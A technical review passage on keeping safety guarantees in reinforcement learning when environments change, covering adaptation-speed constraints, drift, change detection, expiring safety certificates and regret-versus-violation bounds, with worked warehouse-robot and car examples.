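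A limit on adaptation time is arguably redundant, because a limit on positive violation already penalises slow adaptation. If a robot's threshold is 2 near misses a shift and it causes 4 after a change, each shift of delay adds 2 to its positive violation. A limit on time alone could also mislead, because an agent that kills someone in the first shift but adapts by the second would meet it.

The better argument for treating adjustment speed as a safety constraint is that it lets an agent act earlier. An agent can count violations only after they happen, but it can compare a change it expects with changes it has recovered from before. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses the constraint in this way. It treats a stretch of road that is not dangerous in itself as unsafe for an agent that could not adapt to it in time, although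 a faster learner could use the same road.

The July paper uses the same kind of ratio as the May paper, ρ = A/C. Here A is how far the agent expects the context to move over the next ten updates, and C is its capacity to adapt. To calculate C, the designer collects the changes in training runs after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a tolerated level for a set period, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. If ρ is above 1, the cost that the agent accepts for an action falls from its normal value τ₀ to τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1), where λ sets the strength of the response.

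For example, with A = 3, C = 2, τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the accepted cost falls to 0.4. A shield then replaces any action whose predicted cost exceeds this limit. The agent can also learn from a reward penalty that grows with ρ.

The method can overestimate capacity because it uses only the changes the agent recovered from. Suppose the agent goes through a hundred changes of size 3 and recovers from ten. All ten recorded changes have size 3, so C is 3 whichever quantile the designer picks. The method would then treat another change of that size as manageable, although the agent has failed nine times out of ten.

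Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise kept changing. At each step, the traffic had a 50 per cent chance of switching to a different pattern. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten training runs of 20,000 steps.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
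|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Soon after a switch, the combined version had about a third fewer violations than the unprotected car. This is weak evidence for the theory that slow adaptation causes the harm. If it did, the unprotected car should have had more violations just after a switch than later, but its two rates are almost the same. With a switch every second step on average, each window of 1,000 steps contains about 500 switches, so the test cannot isolate recovery from any one of them. The paper acknowledges this overlap.

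Some of the figures are also inconsistent. For the penalty-only and shield-only versions, the worst 1,000 steps have a lower violation rate than the average 1,000 steps after a switch, which is impossible if both follow the paper's definitions and come from the same runs. The comparison between versions is therefore weak evidence. The paper also doesn't fully report how well the car drove, so it's unclear how much the extra caution worsened its driving.

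Its theory offers a more useful way to state a guarantee. If dynamics and costs vary smoothly with context, the probability of a violation is at most α + Lδ, where α is the risk before the change, δ is the size of the change and L is how sensitive safety is to the change. With α = 1 per cent, L = 2 per cent and δ = 3, the risk is at most 7 per cent. This bound makes clear how much change the guarantee covers, but calculating it requires knowing L and the actual change, not just the forecast change.

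### The risk of loosening a constraint wrongly

An agent that can revise its own constraints might loosen one by mistake. A fixed speed limit of 8.9 m/s would be slow for a dry road, but a sensor fault could not raise it. A car that calculates its own limit and mistakes ice for dry asphalt will set the limit at 16.6 m/s and need 70 metres to stop.

Tomashevskiy replies that the high-level goals stay fixed. In LILAC+, the method in the May paper, the agent may change its following distance or speed but not the aim of avoiding collisions. This prevents the agent from deciding that collisions are acceptable, but it doesn't help the car on the ice, which has the right goal and a wrong estimate of friction. Tomashevskiy accepts that constraints may not match the real safety requirements if the agent misreads its context, especially after an abrupt or unfamiliar change.

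A stronger safeguard is to let the agent tighten its limits but never loosen them beyond a value that people have set. The formula in the July paper does this by letting the accepted cost fall below τ₀ but not rise above it. But the agent compares that threshold with its own prediction of an action's cost, and the prediction depends on the estimated context. If the agent underestimates the cost, the effect is the same as a looser threshold.

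The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. A car that treats a dry road as icy drives at 8.9 m/s when it could stop in under 6 metres, so it only loses time. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for loosening a constraint than for tightening it. If the best estimate of friction is 0.7 but the lower confidence bound is 0.4, the car should drive at no more than 12.5 m/s. The guarantee then holds only with the probability that friction is at least 0.4.

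Keeping every constraint fixed is not generally safe either, since the car with a fixed limit of 16.6 m/s fails on ice even though it makes no error. A fixed limit is safe only if people chose it for the worst conditions the car will ever meet, and they may not know what those are. The objection is strongest where the link between goal and constraint is itself learned. For braking, the link is a law of physics, and the car has to estimate only one number. There is no such formula for predicting how many near misses a new shift pattern will cause. Setting a threshold like "2 near misses a shift" also requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which the robot can't make by measuring the warehouse. If the robot set the threshold from last month's average, a bad month would raise the limit for the next one.

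## Why change makes a safety guarantee harder to keep

An agent may be unable to keep a safety guarantee once the environment changes, even if the guarantee states its conditions, period and threshold exactly. Five arguments support this claim. Each depends on an assumption that is false in some applications, and an argument no longer applies if a designer can make its assumption false.

### Old data lose value

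An agent estimates the cost of a policy from past episodes. If the cost keeps drifting, there are too few recent episodes for a precise estimate, and older ones reflect conditions that no longer hold. The estimate therefore never becomes exact, and the agent needs a safety margin for as long as it runs.

To see how large the margin is, suppose that the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 1, that its expected value moves by at most D per episode, and that the agent averages the last w episodes. The average can be wrong for two reasons:

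- Sampling error comes from chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the mean of w independent costs lies within √(ln 40 / 2w) of its expected value with 95 per cent probability. This is about 1.36/√w.
- Drift error comes from age. The episodes are about w/2 episodes old on average, so the expected cost has moved by at most about Dw/2 since then.

With D = 0.001, the errors are:

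| Episodes used | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| 123 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The total 1.36/√w + Dw/2 is smallest when w = (1.36/D)^(2/3). The sampling error there is Dw, twice the drift error, so the total is 1.5Dw, or about 1.84 × D^(1/3). For D = 0.001, the best window is about 123 episodes and the error is about 0.18, however long the agent has been running. Without drift, 10,000 episodes would reduce the error to about 0.014, and more episodes would reduce it further. Because the error grows with the cube root of D, the drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error.

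If the threshold is 0.3, the agent can adopt only policies with an estimated cost of at most 0.12, so it will usually reject a safe policy whose true cost is 0.2. In a fixed environment, it rejects such policies only temporarily. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds a margin to every estimated cost that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

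The same cube root appears in other problems. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same trade-off for programs that sort examples into two classes. If the data shift by at most Δ per step, the best achievable error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3), where ν measures the complexity of the programs under consideration. The cube root also applies to methods that don't use a window. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that estimates a drifting quantity from noisy data, given a limit on the sum of its squared movements. If that limit equals the total for steps of size D, the bound on the typical error is proportional to D^(1/3). The constant in the proof is very small, so this result supports the cube root but not the figure of 0.18.

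An agent may also fail to detect that its data are out of date. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results in untried situations and gives each prediction an error bar. The model assumes that the dynamics stay the same, so its error bars shrink as data accumulate, even if the data are old. An agent that keeps all its data can therefore make wrong predictions with small error bars. The paper's corrected error bound adds a term for the change in dynamics since the oldest episode in memory.

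Iten and colleagues tested whether discarding old data helps a learner adapt to change, using a radio-controlled car that learned to park by sliding into place. From the 14th episode, they gradually reduced the car's maximum throttle. After 30 episodes, a version that periodically emptied its memory could still park, while a version that kept all its data could not. The task had no safety constraint, so the test shows only a loss of performance.

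The argument fails if the drift stops or follows a pattern the agent can learn, because old data then remain useful. Collecting more data per episode also reduces the error. If 100 robots in the same warehouse pooled independent measurements, the best window would be about 26 episodes and the error about 0.04.

Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm can also choose a good window when D is unknown. It compares the estimate from the latest r observations with the one from the latest 2r, and keeps doubling the window until the two differ by too much. Its error is within a constant factor of what it could achieve if the drift were known. But that error still depends on the unknown drift, so without some limit on D the agent can't calculate how large a safety margin it needs.

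### Detection takes time

Suppose an agent learns about danger only from its own violations, which sometimes happen by chance even in normal conditions. After an abrupt change, it needs to see several violations before it can tell the change from bad luck. Until then it follows its old policy, so some harm occurs before it can respond.

Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, studies how soon after a change a detector can raise the alarm for a given rate of false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), describes the standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). CUSUM keeps a score that starts at zero. Each observation adds the logarithm of a ratio, the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before. The score never falls below zero, and the detector raises the alarm when the score reaches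 a threshold.

Suppose the share of steps with a violation rises from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and the designer tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 steps. Each violation adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the score, and each safe step changes it by ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. The threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21. Six violations in a row would be enough to reach it, but 39 safe steps cancel the effect of one violation. After the change, the average gain per step is

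0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.0413.

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how easy it is to tell the new conditions from the old ones. The expected delay is therefore about 9.21/0.0413 ≈ 223 steps. At a violation rate of 5 per cent per step, the agent commits about 11 violations in that time, about 2 of which would have happened without the change.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the formula to language models that start to make things up, and explains it in terms of evidence. Each observation supplies a certain amount of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms determines how much the detector must collect. A cleverer detector would not help much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the work of statistician Gary Lorden, he showed in 1971 that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay, to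 a first approximation, as false alarms become rare.

Smaller changes can cause more violations before the alarm than larger ones:

| Violation rate after the change | Delay in steps | Violations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,350 | 47 |
| 5% | 223 | 11 |
| 20% | 21 | 4 |

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves a similar pattern for a general class of detectors. These detectors can find any fixed rise in an average, and their delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, but the delay is longer for smaller rises.

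A designer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. At one false alarm per 100 steps, the delay in the main example halves to about 112 steps, with 5 or 6 violations. But false alarms would then interrupt the agent's work 100 times as often.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the designer knows both violation rates exactly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers the case where the designer knows only an upper limit on the normal average. The delay then depends on the normal condition that is hardest to tell from the new one. If the normal rate could be anything up to 2 per cent, the average evidence per step falls to 0.0163 and the delay grows to about 566 steps, during which about 28 violations occur. The formula also assumes independent observations, but near misses in a crowded warehouse tend to cluster.

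The argument fails if someone announces the change or if the agent has a better signal than its own violations. Suppose the robot measures its braking distance, which normally averages 1 metre with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a wet floor raises the average to 1.3 metres. Each stop then provides 0.3²/(2 × 0.1²) = 4.5 units of evidence, so about two stops are enough to detect the change, and neither has to end in a near miss. But this works only for dangers that affect braking, so it would not detect a crowd of new workers.

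### Safety certificates expire

Before an agent explores, engineers may certify certain actions or a fallback policy as safe, based on measurements made under the current dynamics. If the dynamics later change, the certified behaviour can become dangerous while the agent still relies on it.

SafeOpt, a widely used method of safe exploration, shows how this happens. It belongs to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that tune a system's settings by trial and use a statistical model to choose each trial. SafeOpt begins with at least one setting that is known to be safe and expands the safe set outwards. (Here the set contains settings, such as speeds, instead of states.)

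Suppose the warehouse robot, driving at 1 m/s, stops half a metre short of an obstacle. If each extra 0.1 m/s can reduce this gap by at most 0.2 metres, we know without a test that every speed up to 1.25 m/s is safe. The robot tries 1.25 m/s and finds a gap of 0.3 metres, so speeds up to 1.4 m/s are also safe. As *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains, SafeOpt requires that the safe set, here the speeds certified as safe, never shrinks. This does no harm in a fixed environment. But if the floor gets wet and every gap shrinks by 0.4 metres, the robot will hit the obstacle at 1.25 m/s, a speed it has tested and certified.

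Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, produced such failures with a small four-rotor drone. They used SafeOpt to tune the drone's position controller, then weakened the separate controller that keeps the drone level. In simulation, the drone crashed in all 50 runs after the change with a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring, but in none with a version that had already stopped. On a real drone, with a larger change, each version led to crashes in 2 of 10 runs.

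The paper's own method, ETSO, compares each flight with the model's prediction. If they differ too much, it discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts to explore again. It had no crashes in either test. The simulated result is much stronger evidence than the hardware result, which is weak by itself because a method that crashes in a fifth of its runs would still complete ten without a crash about 11 per cent of the time.

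Holzapfel and colleagues call a prior safety guarantee against arbitrary change an ill-posed problem. Their own guarantee needs four assumptions:

- The backup controller, and settings close to it, are safe in every condition that can arise.
- A minimum time passes between changes.
- The method detects every change that matters.
- The settings in use at the moment of a change do not make the drone crash before the method reacts.

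The assumption that changes will be detected conflicts with the aim of avoiding false alarms. To limit the chance of a false alarm over an endless run, the theory requires an alarm threshold that rises over time, so later changes may go undetected. The researchers therefore used a lower threshold than the theory prescribes.

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) recovers a guarantee without detecting changes. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, assumes a known limit on how much the safety measure can change at each time step, and subtracts this amount from its estimates. If the robot's stopping gap can shrink by at most 0.05 metres per shift, the certificate for 1.25 m/s lasts six shifts and the one for 1 m/s lasts ten, unless the robot tests them again. The speed of 1.4 m/s, which had no margin, loses its certificate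 after the first shift. The safe set can therefore shrink, and the robot needs to test regularly to maintain it.

The theorem states that, with a chosen probability, every setting in the safe set is safe at every time step. Besides the limit on change, it assumes an initial set of safe settings, a known limit on how sharply safety varies between neighbouring settings, and a statistical model that suits the problem. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) relies on similar assumptions for agents that move between states.

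In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained about 74 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40 per cent less of the region that was actually safe. TVSafeOpt's total regret was about 75 per cent higher. Its safe sets still contained some unsafe settings. The theorem does not rule this out, because the tested version left out the limits on change, which are hard to estimate in practice.

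A fallback policy can become unsafe in the same way. Liu and colleagues' first algorithm runs a known safe policy until it has enough data to try others. In the warehouse, this could be the slow route, with 1 near miss per shift against a limit of 2. If new shelving raises that to 2.5 near misses, the robot breaks the limit on every shift that it uses the fallback. The agent could instead stay in conditions it knows well, but Tomashevskiy points out that this protects it only while some familiar conditions remain, and that even slow change can eventually affect all of them.

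The argument fails if the environment changes slowly enough for retesting to keep up, or if the agent has a fallback that stays safe however the environment changes. A warehouse robot can usually fall back on stopping, but a drone in the air cannot, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision.

### Exploration has to be repeated

In a fixed environment, an agent faces the risk of learning only once. Liu and colleagues prove that an agent with a known safe policy can, with high probability, learn without any violations. They also prove that an agent without one can keep its total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. But if the environment changes in a way that invalidates what the agent has learned, and the agent can relearn only by trying actions with uncertain results, it faces the risk again after each such change.

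Suppose the environment changes every month, and each change leads to a new period of exploration with a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. If the periods are independent, the chance of at least one failure in five years is about 95 per cent. To keep its lifetime risk below 5 per cent, the agent has to allow less risk each time, for example 0.05/(k(k + 1)) in the kth period. By the 60th period, the allowed risk is about 1 in 73,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent then needs about 3.2 times as many episodes as it would with a 5 per cent allowance to get an equally precise estimate. Exploration therefore gets slower even if the environment keeps changing at the same pace.

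The time between changes also limits which dangers the agent can rule out. If conditions change every 1,000 attempts, the robot never gets the roughly 3,000 attempts it needs to rule out an accident rate of one in 1,000. Even 1,000 attempts without an accident show only that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000, and by then conditions have changed.

Methods for changing environments often explore forever by design. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) analyses an algorithm that gradually forgets old data, so its uncertainty never disappears and it never becomes permanently overconfident. The analysis does not require all the algorithm's error bars to be right in every round at once. This is acceptable for reward, because a mistake loses one round's reward. The requirement is harder to drop for a guarantee of lifetime safety, because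 the small risks of all the rounds add up.

The way an agent explores can make the repeated risk worse. Iten and colleagues give their agents a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. When an agent clears its memory, those predictions become uncertain everywhere, including in dangerous situations the agent had already learned to avoid. Without a cost constraint, the bonus could lead the agent back into them.

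A safer way to refresh data is to return regularly to an established policy. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes this for medical treatment. When the patient population drifts gradually, the method gives less weight to records from earlier patients and alternates between the standard of care and treatments that the algorithm chooses. The results of standard care supply up-to-date data for setting the safety limits. However, the algorithm can try to improve treatment only part of the time, and standard care must remain safe for the new patients.

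The argument fails to the extent that what the robot has learned still holds after the change. If the robot knows how its braking distance depends on speed and friction, it can estimate the friction from a gentle stop at low speed and recalculate its braking distance for every speed. If summer conditions return, it can reuse what it learned the previous summer. Engineers can also move the exploration into a simulator, but they must update the simulator after each change, which requires data about the new conditions.

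### Every available policy can become unsafe

The other four arguments apply even when a safe policy exists, because the agent may not find or confirm it in time. But the definition of a changing environment doesn't ensure that one exists. If costs rise or the threshold falls until every policy's cost exceeds the threshold, no learning rule can keep the guarantee.

Proofs usually exclude this case by assumption. Ding and Lavaei assume that every episode has a feasible policy. They also assume either that the agent knows how much the constraint function and dynamics vary within each block of episodes, or that some policy in every episode meets the constraint with a known margin γ. With this margin, the Lagrange multiplier never needs to exceed H/γ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and the reward per step is at most 1.

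Slow drift can use up the margin. If near misses on the slow route start at 1 per shift and rise by 0.1 every month, the margin below the limit of 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.1 after nine months and to zero after ten. After nine months the upper bound on the multiplier is ten times its starting value, and after ten the proof no longer applies.

A period without a feasible policy can also distort what the agent does afterwards. Suppose that in a busy season the fast route causes 10 near misses per shift and the slow route 3. After each shift, the self-adjusting fine λ rises by half the excess over the limit. The robot takes the slow route, the safer of the two, but λ still rises by 0.5 per shift. If λ starts at 1.5, it reaches 51.5 after 100 shifts. When normal conditions return and the slow route again causes 1 near miss, λ falls by only 0.5 per shift. The robot therefore avoids the fast route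 for about another 100 shifts, as long as the busy season lasted, although it could safely use it a third of the time. This errs on the side of safety but reduces the number of parcels delivered.

Sometimes a safe policy exists but the agent can't confirm that it is safe. With drift of 0.001 per episode, the estimate from the best window can be wrong by 0.18. If the threshold is 0.1, the agent can't use these data alone to certify even a policy that has never caused any cost. Doing so would require drift below about 0.00016 per episode. TVSafeOpt's safe set may become empty either because no safe setting remains or because the algorithm's margins exclude every safe setting. The algorithm then stops, but its theorem covers only settings in the safe set, so it does not establish that stopping is safe.

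The safety claims for LILAC+, Tomashevskiy's method for adjusting constraints, similarly require that each step have at least one action that satisfies all the current constraints, or a feasible fallback. One of these constraints divides the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps, so an agent that has used up its budget may have no permitted action left, even if the environment has not changed.

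The argument fails if the agent always has an action that meets the constraint, such as parking or handing control to a person who can take over in time. Otherwise, people have to decide in advance what the agent should do when it cannot comply. They could program the warehouse robot to take the route with the fewest near misses and report that it is over the limit. This would reduce the harm but would not keep the guarantee.

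## What has been proved about learning under changing constraints

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no learning rule can guarantee both near-best reward and little violation when the constraint may change arbitrarily, even if a safe policy always exists. Later theorems avoid this limit by comparing the agent with a weaker benchmark or by restricting how much the constraint changes.

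### Why an agent can't always have both

Suppose an agent has 1,000 rounds and two actions. "Go" earns 1, while "wait" earns nothing and costs nothing. The total cost over all the rounds must not exceed zero. In the first 500 rounds, each go costs 1. After that, there are two possibilities:

- In world A, each go has a cost of −1, which offsets one earlier violation.
- In world B, each go costs 1 again.

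The worlds look identical for the first 500 rounds, so the agent must choose how often to go without knowing which world it is in. Suppose it goes x times in those rounds. In world A, always going earns 1,000 with zero total violation, while the agent can earn at most x + 500, so its regret is at least 500 − x. In world B, nothing offsets the early violations, so its total violation is at least x.

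These two numbers add up to at least 500, so one of them is at least 250. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the expected value of x. With K rounds instead of 1,000, either regret in A or violation in B is at least K/4, so the larger of the two averages at least 1/4 per round, however long the agent learns.

Mannor and colleagues used a different game for their proof, in which an opponent reacts to the agent. A bold action always earns 1, and the opponent sets its cost to 1 or −1 in each round. A timid action always has a cost of −1 but earns 0 or less. The opponent keeps the bold action's cost at 1 until the agent has chosen it in at most three quarters of all rounds, then sets the cost to −1 for the same number of rounds, and repeats. At the end of each cycle, the bold action's cost has been 1 in exactly half the rounds, so always choosing it would have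 met the constraint and earned 1 per round. An agent that keeps to the constraint has earned at most 7/8 per round.

They also showed that if the bold action is costly in a share q of the rounds, the best an agent can guarantee in this game is 1 − q per round. With q = 1/2, that is half of what the best fixed policy would have earned.

The difficulty comes from changing constraints rather than changing rewards. The same paper shows that an agent can match the best fixed policy if its costs depend only on its own actions, even when an opponent controls the rewards.

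### How the result depends on the benchmark

In world A, the policy of always going breaks the constraint in each of the first 500 rounds and makes up for it later. Few safety engineers would want a car to match a policy like that. Other benchmarks give very different targets:

| Benchmark | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy that meets the constraint on average | 1,000 | 0 |
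| One fixed policy that meets the constraint in every round | 0 | 0 |
| The best policy for each round, which must meet that round's constraint | 500 | 0 |

An agent that always waits never violates the constraint and does as well as the benchmark, which is the fixed policy that is safe in every round, so the impossibility no longer holds. But this benchmark is a low standard, because it rules out a route through the warehouse for the whole year if the route is dangerous for one month.

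*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses an intermediate standard, a policy that must stay within its budget over every window of a set length. In world A, a window of 100 rounds is enough to rule out the policy of always going, because nothing in the first 100 rounds offsets the cost.

Dynamic regret compares the agent with a benchmark that may change its policy from round to round. In this example, an agent can come close to that benchmark. Suppose it normally waits, but tries going once every 32 rounds and continues to go after a try proves harmless. It violates the constraint 15 times in the first half. In world A, it then notices the change within 32 rounds, so its regret is at most 31. In world B, it violates the constraint 31 times in all. Both numbers are about √1,000, far below 250. The agent does well because there is only one change, and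 each further change would add to its losses.

A bound "of order √K" on regret or violation means that the total grows no faster than a constant times √K, usually with some logarithmic factors. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) proves that both are of order √K for CMDPs with fixed transition probabilities, even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily. Regret here is measured against a fixed policy that is safe in every episode.

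This bound requires strict feasibility, meaning that some policy meets the constraint in every episode by a large enough margin γ. With a single constraint, γ must be at least H√112/K^(1/8), where H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of episodes. If H = 10 and γ = 1, this takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ episodes. With fewer episodes, the paper's guarantee for both regret and violation is only of order K^(3/4).

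### Settling for part of the reward

An agent can also keep the harder benchmark, the fixed policy that is safe on average, and aim for only a fraction of its reward. It does this by mixing that policy with a cautious one. Suppose waiting has a cost of −1/4 instead of zero. An agent that goes a fifth of the time and waits otherwise then has an expected cost of at most 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 in every round, however the environment changes. In world A it earns 200 of the possible 1,000.

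In a CMDP with H steps, the safe share of the ambitious policy is γ/(γ + H). The 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues guarantees a reward of that order, again with violation of order √K. With γ = 1 and H = 10, the share is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With no margin (γ = 0), the share is zero, so an agent that earns no reward still meets the reward guarantee.

### Restarts with a known amount of change

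Ding and Lavaei compare their agent with the best policy for each episode and let everything change, including the transition probabilities. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It makes each action more likely according to its estimated future reward plus μ times its estimated contribution to meeting the constraint, where μ is the Lagrange multiplier.
2. It runs the new policy for one episode and adjusts μ according to the estimated violation.
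3. It estimates rewards and costs again from recent episodes only, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

To cope with change, the algorithm discards its data at regular intervals and, at different regular intervals, resets the policy so that every action is equally likely. To set these intervals, the designer has to know the variation budget and how much the best policy will change, which together are called B. In the version for small problems with a known margin γ, the algorithm resets the policy every (K/B)^(2/3) episodes, where K is the total number of episodes, ignoring factors that don't depend on K or B. With a million episodes and B = 8, it resets the policy every 2,500 episodes, or 400 times.

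After each reset, the agent chooses its actions completely at random for one episode. This ensures that it explores the new conditions, but a warehouse robot acting this way would soon hit something. The theorem includes the harm from these episodes in the total but does not prevent it.

With a known margin, regret and violation are both of order K^(2/3)B^(1/3)/γ. Without a known margin, the multiplier could grow without limit, so the algorithm pulls it back towards zero at each update. The algorithm must also be given the amount by which the constraint and the dynamics will change between restarts. Ding and Lavaei consider this realistic for energy systems, where operators forecast demand. The designer can then trade reward against safety. One setting gives regret of order K^(2/3) and violation of order K^(5/6), and another gives K^(3/4) for both.

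These bounds guarantee that the average violation per episode falls towards zero only if change slows down over time. If the environment changes at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to K, say B = DK, and K^(2/3)B^(1/3) becomes D^(1/3)K. The bound on the average violation then stays at about D^(1/3), however long the agent learns. The same cube root limits the accuracy of an agent's estimates when its data go out of date.

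### Restarts with a tightened constraint

Wei and colleagues make the agent aim for a stricter limit than the real one. If the limit is 2 near misses per shift, the agent might aim for 1.9. It gives up some reward, but over 1,000 shifts it has 100 fewer near misses than the limit allows, and this margin can offset violations from when it was learning.

The algorithm for small problems keeps one table of estimated rewards and another of estimated safety benefits. It also keeps a running total of the safety shortfall, which grows when the agent misses the stricter threshold and shrinks when it does better. The larger the shortfall, the more weight the agent gives to safety. The algorithm divides the K episodes into blocks of K^(3/5)/B^(2/3) episodes, where B is now the variation budget alone. At the end of each block, it updates the shortfall and resets both tables to the highest possible values.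 The agent therefore starts each block assuming that every action is as rewarding and as safe as it could be, and corrects that assumption only by trying actions.

If the designer knows the budget B, the regret bound is of order K^(4/5)B^(1/3). Under steady change, B = DK and the bound grows faster than K. Total regret can never grow faster than K, so the bound is then uninformative.

If the designer doesn't know the budget B, a second algorithm learns a good guess by running the first for K^(5/9) episodes at a time, each time with one of several candidate values. A candidate earns a high score only if the agent met its constraint during that period. The regret rises to order K^(8/9). Wrong guesses also make the agent less safe. If the guess is too low, the agent keeps using old data for too long after a change.

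The exponent greatly affects how many episodes an agent needs. To halve average regret, an agent needs 4 times as many episodes if total regret is of order √K, 8 times as many for K^(2/3), 32 times for K^(4/5) and 512 times for K^(8/9).

### What "zero violation" means

Wei and colleagues prove a constraint violation of zero for both versions, meaning that the expected net violation is at most zero. Safe episodes offset unsafe ones in this total, so the agent can still break the constraint in some episodes.

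Their proof bounds net violation by a term that grows like K^0.6, which covers the harm done while learning, minus a term that grows like K^0.8, which is the surplus from aiming for a stricter threshold. At K = 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants, these terms are 1,000 and 10,000. The agent could therefore miss its threshold by 1,000 in total and still finish with a net violation of zero, because the surplus offsets the shortfall.

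The surplus outweighs the harm only after enough episodes. With S states, A actions and a known budget, the theorem requires

K ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/γ)⁵,

where ι is a logarithmic factor, 128 log(√(2SAH) K). Take a small problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1. Even with ι set to 1, the square root is about 7,071, and 16 times that is about 113,000. The fifth power is about 1.85 × 10²⁵. A robot that completed one episode per second would need more than 40 million times the age of the universe. With ι at its actual value, the requirement rises to about 10⁵⁷ episodes.

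Even with 2 states, 2 actions and 2 steps, the condition requires about a trillion episodes when ι is set to 1. Halving the margin multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 32. The bracket in the proof sketch also includes a factor of B^(1/3) that the theorem leaves out, so the requirement may grow with the amount of change too.

Conditions like this come from worst-case proofs, which often use very loose constants. In a simulated grid, the algorithm learned quickly and met its constraint while the environment changed, and the two methods it was compared with did not. The algorithm may therefore still be safe, but the calculation means the theorem can't be the reason to trust it.

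### Counting every violation

Later work uses positive violation, in which safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. For CMDPs with fixed transition probabilities, Stradi and colleagues (2024) prove bounds of order √K + C on both regret and positive violation, where C measures change and is called corruption. Their benchmark is a fixed policy that meets the constraint on average, as in the impossibility result. Their bound doesn't contradict Mannor and colleagues, because C can be as large as K, and the bound is then useless.

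Unlike the variation budget, corruption adds up how far each episode is from a single fixed reference, chosen to make the total as small as possible. Here is how they compare over 1,000 episodes if the cost of one action is the only thing that changes:

| What happens | Variation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| The cost rises by 0.4 halfway through and stays there | 0.4 | 200 |
| The cost is 0.4 higher in ten separate episodes | 8 | 4 |
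| The cost switches between two values 0.4 apart after every episode | about 400 | 200 |

A bound in terms of corruption therefore suits a warehouse with a stable routine and a few unusual days. It is nearly useless after a permanent change, such as new shelving, whereas a variation budget handles that kind of change well. In world A, the cost of going drops from 1 to −1 halfway through, so variation is only 2 but corruption is 1,000.

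Stradi and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the possible error from its estimate of a policy's cost, whereas a cautious agent would add it. With a threshold of 0.3 and a possible error of 0.18, their agent would accept an estimated cost of up to 0.48, while a cautious one would accept only up to 0.12. The subtraction is necessary because a bound on regret requires that the agent never rule out the best permitted policy by mistake. If the errors shrink like 1/√k after k episodes, they add up to about 2√K over K episodes, which produces the √K in the violation bound.

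The agent becomes even more permissive as the environment changes more, because it treats more policies as possibly safe. If it has taken an action 100 times and C is 20, the algorithm also subtracts about 0.2 to allow for extra error. When the designer doesn't know C, the method runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for C and learns which one to follow.

An agent that adds the error to its estimates, as TVSafeOpt does, is much less likely to break the constraint. But it may never try the best policy, so the usual proof of low regret no longer works.

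### Newer results for problems without states

Several of the newest results cover only bandits and related problems, in which an action doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next. They don't apply directly to a robot whose current speed determines whether it can stop later, although ideas from bandits often carry over to full MDPs.

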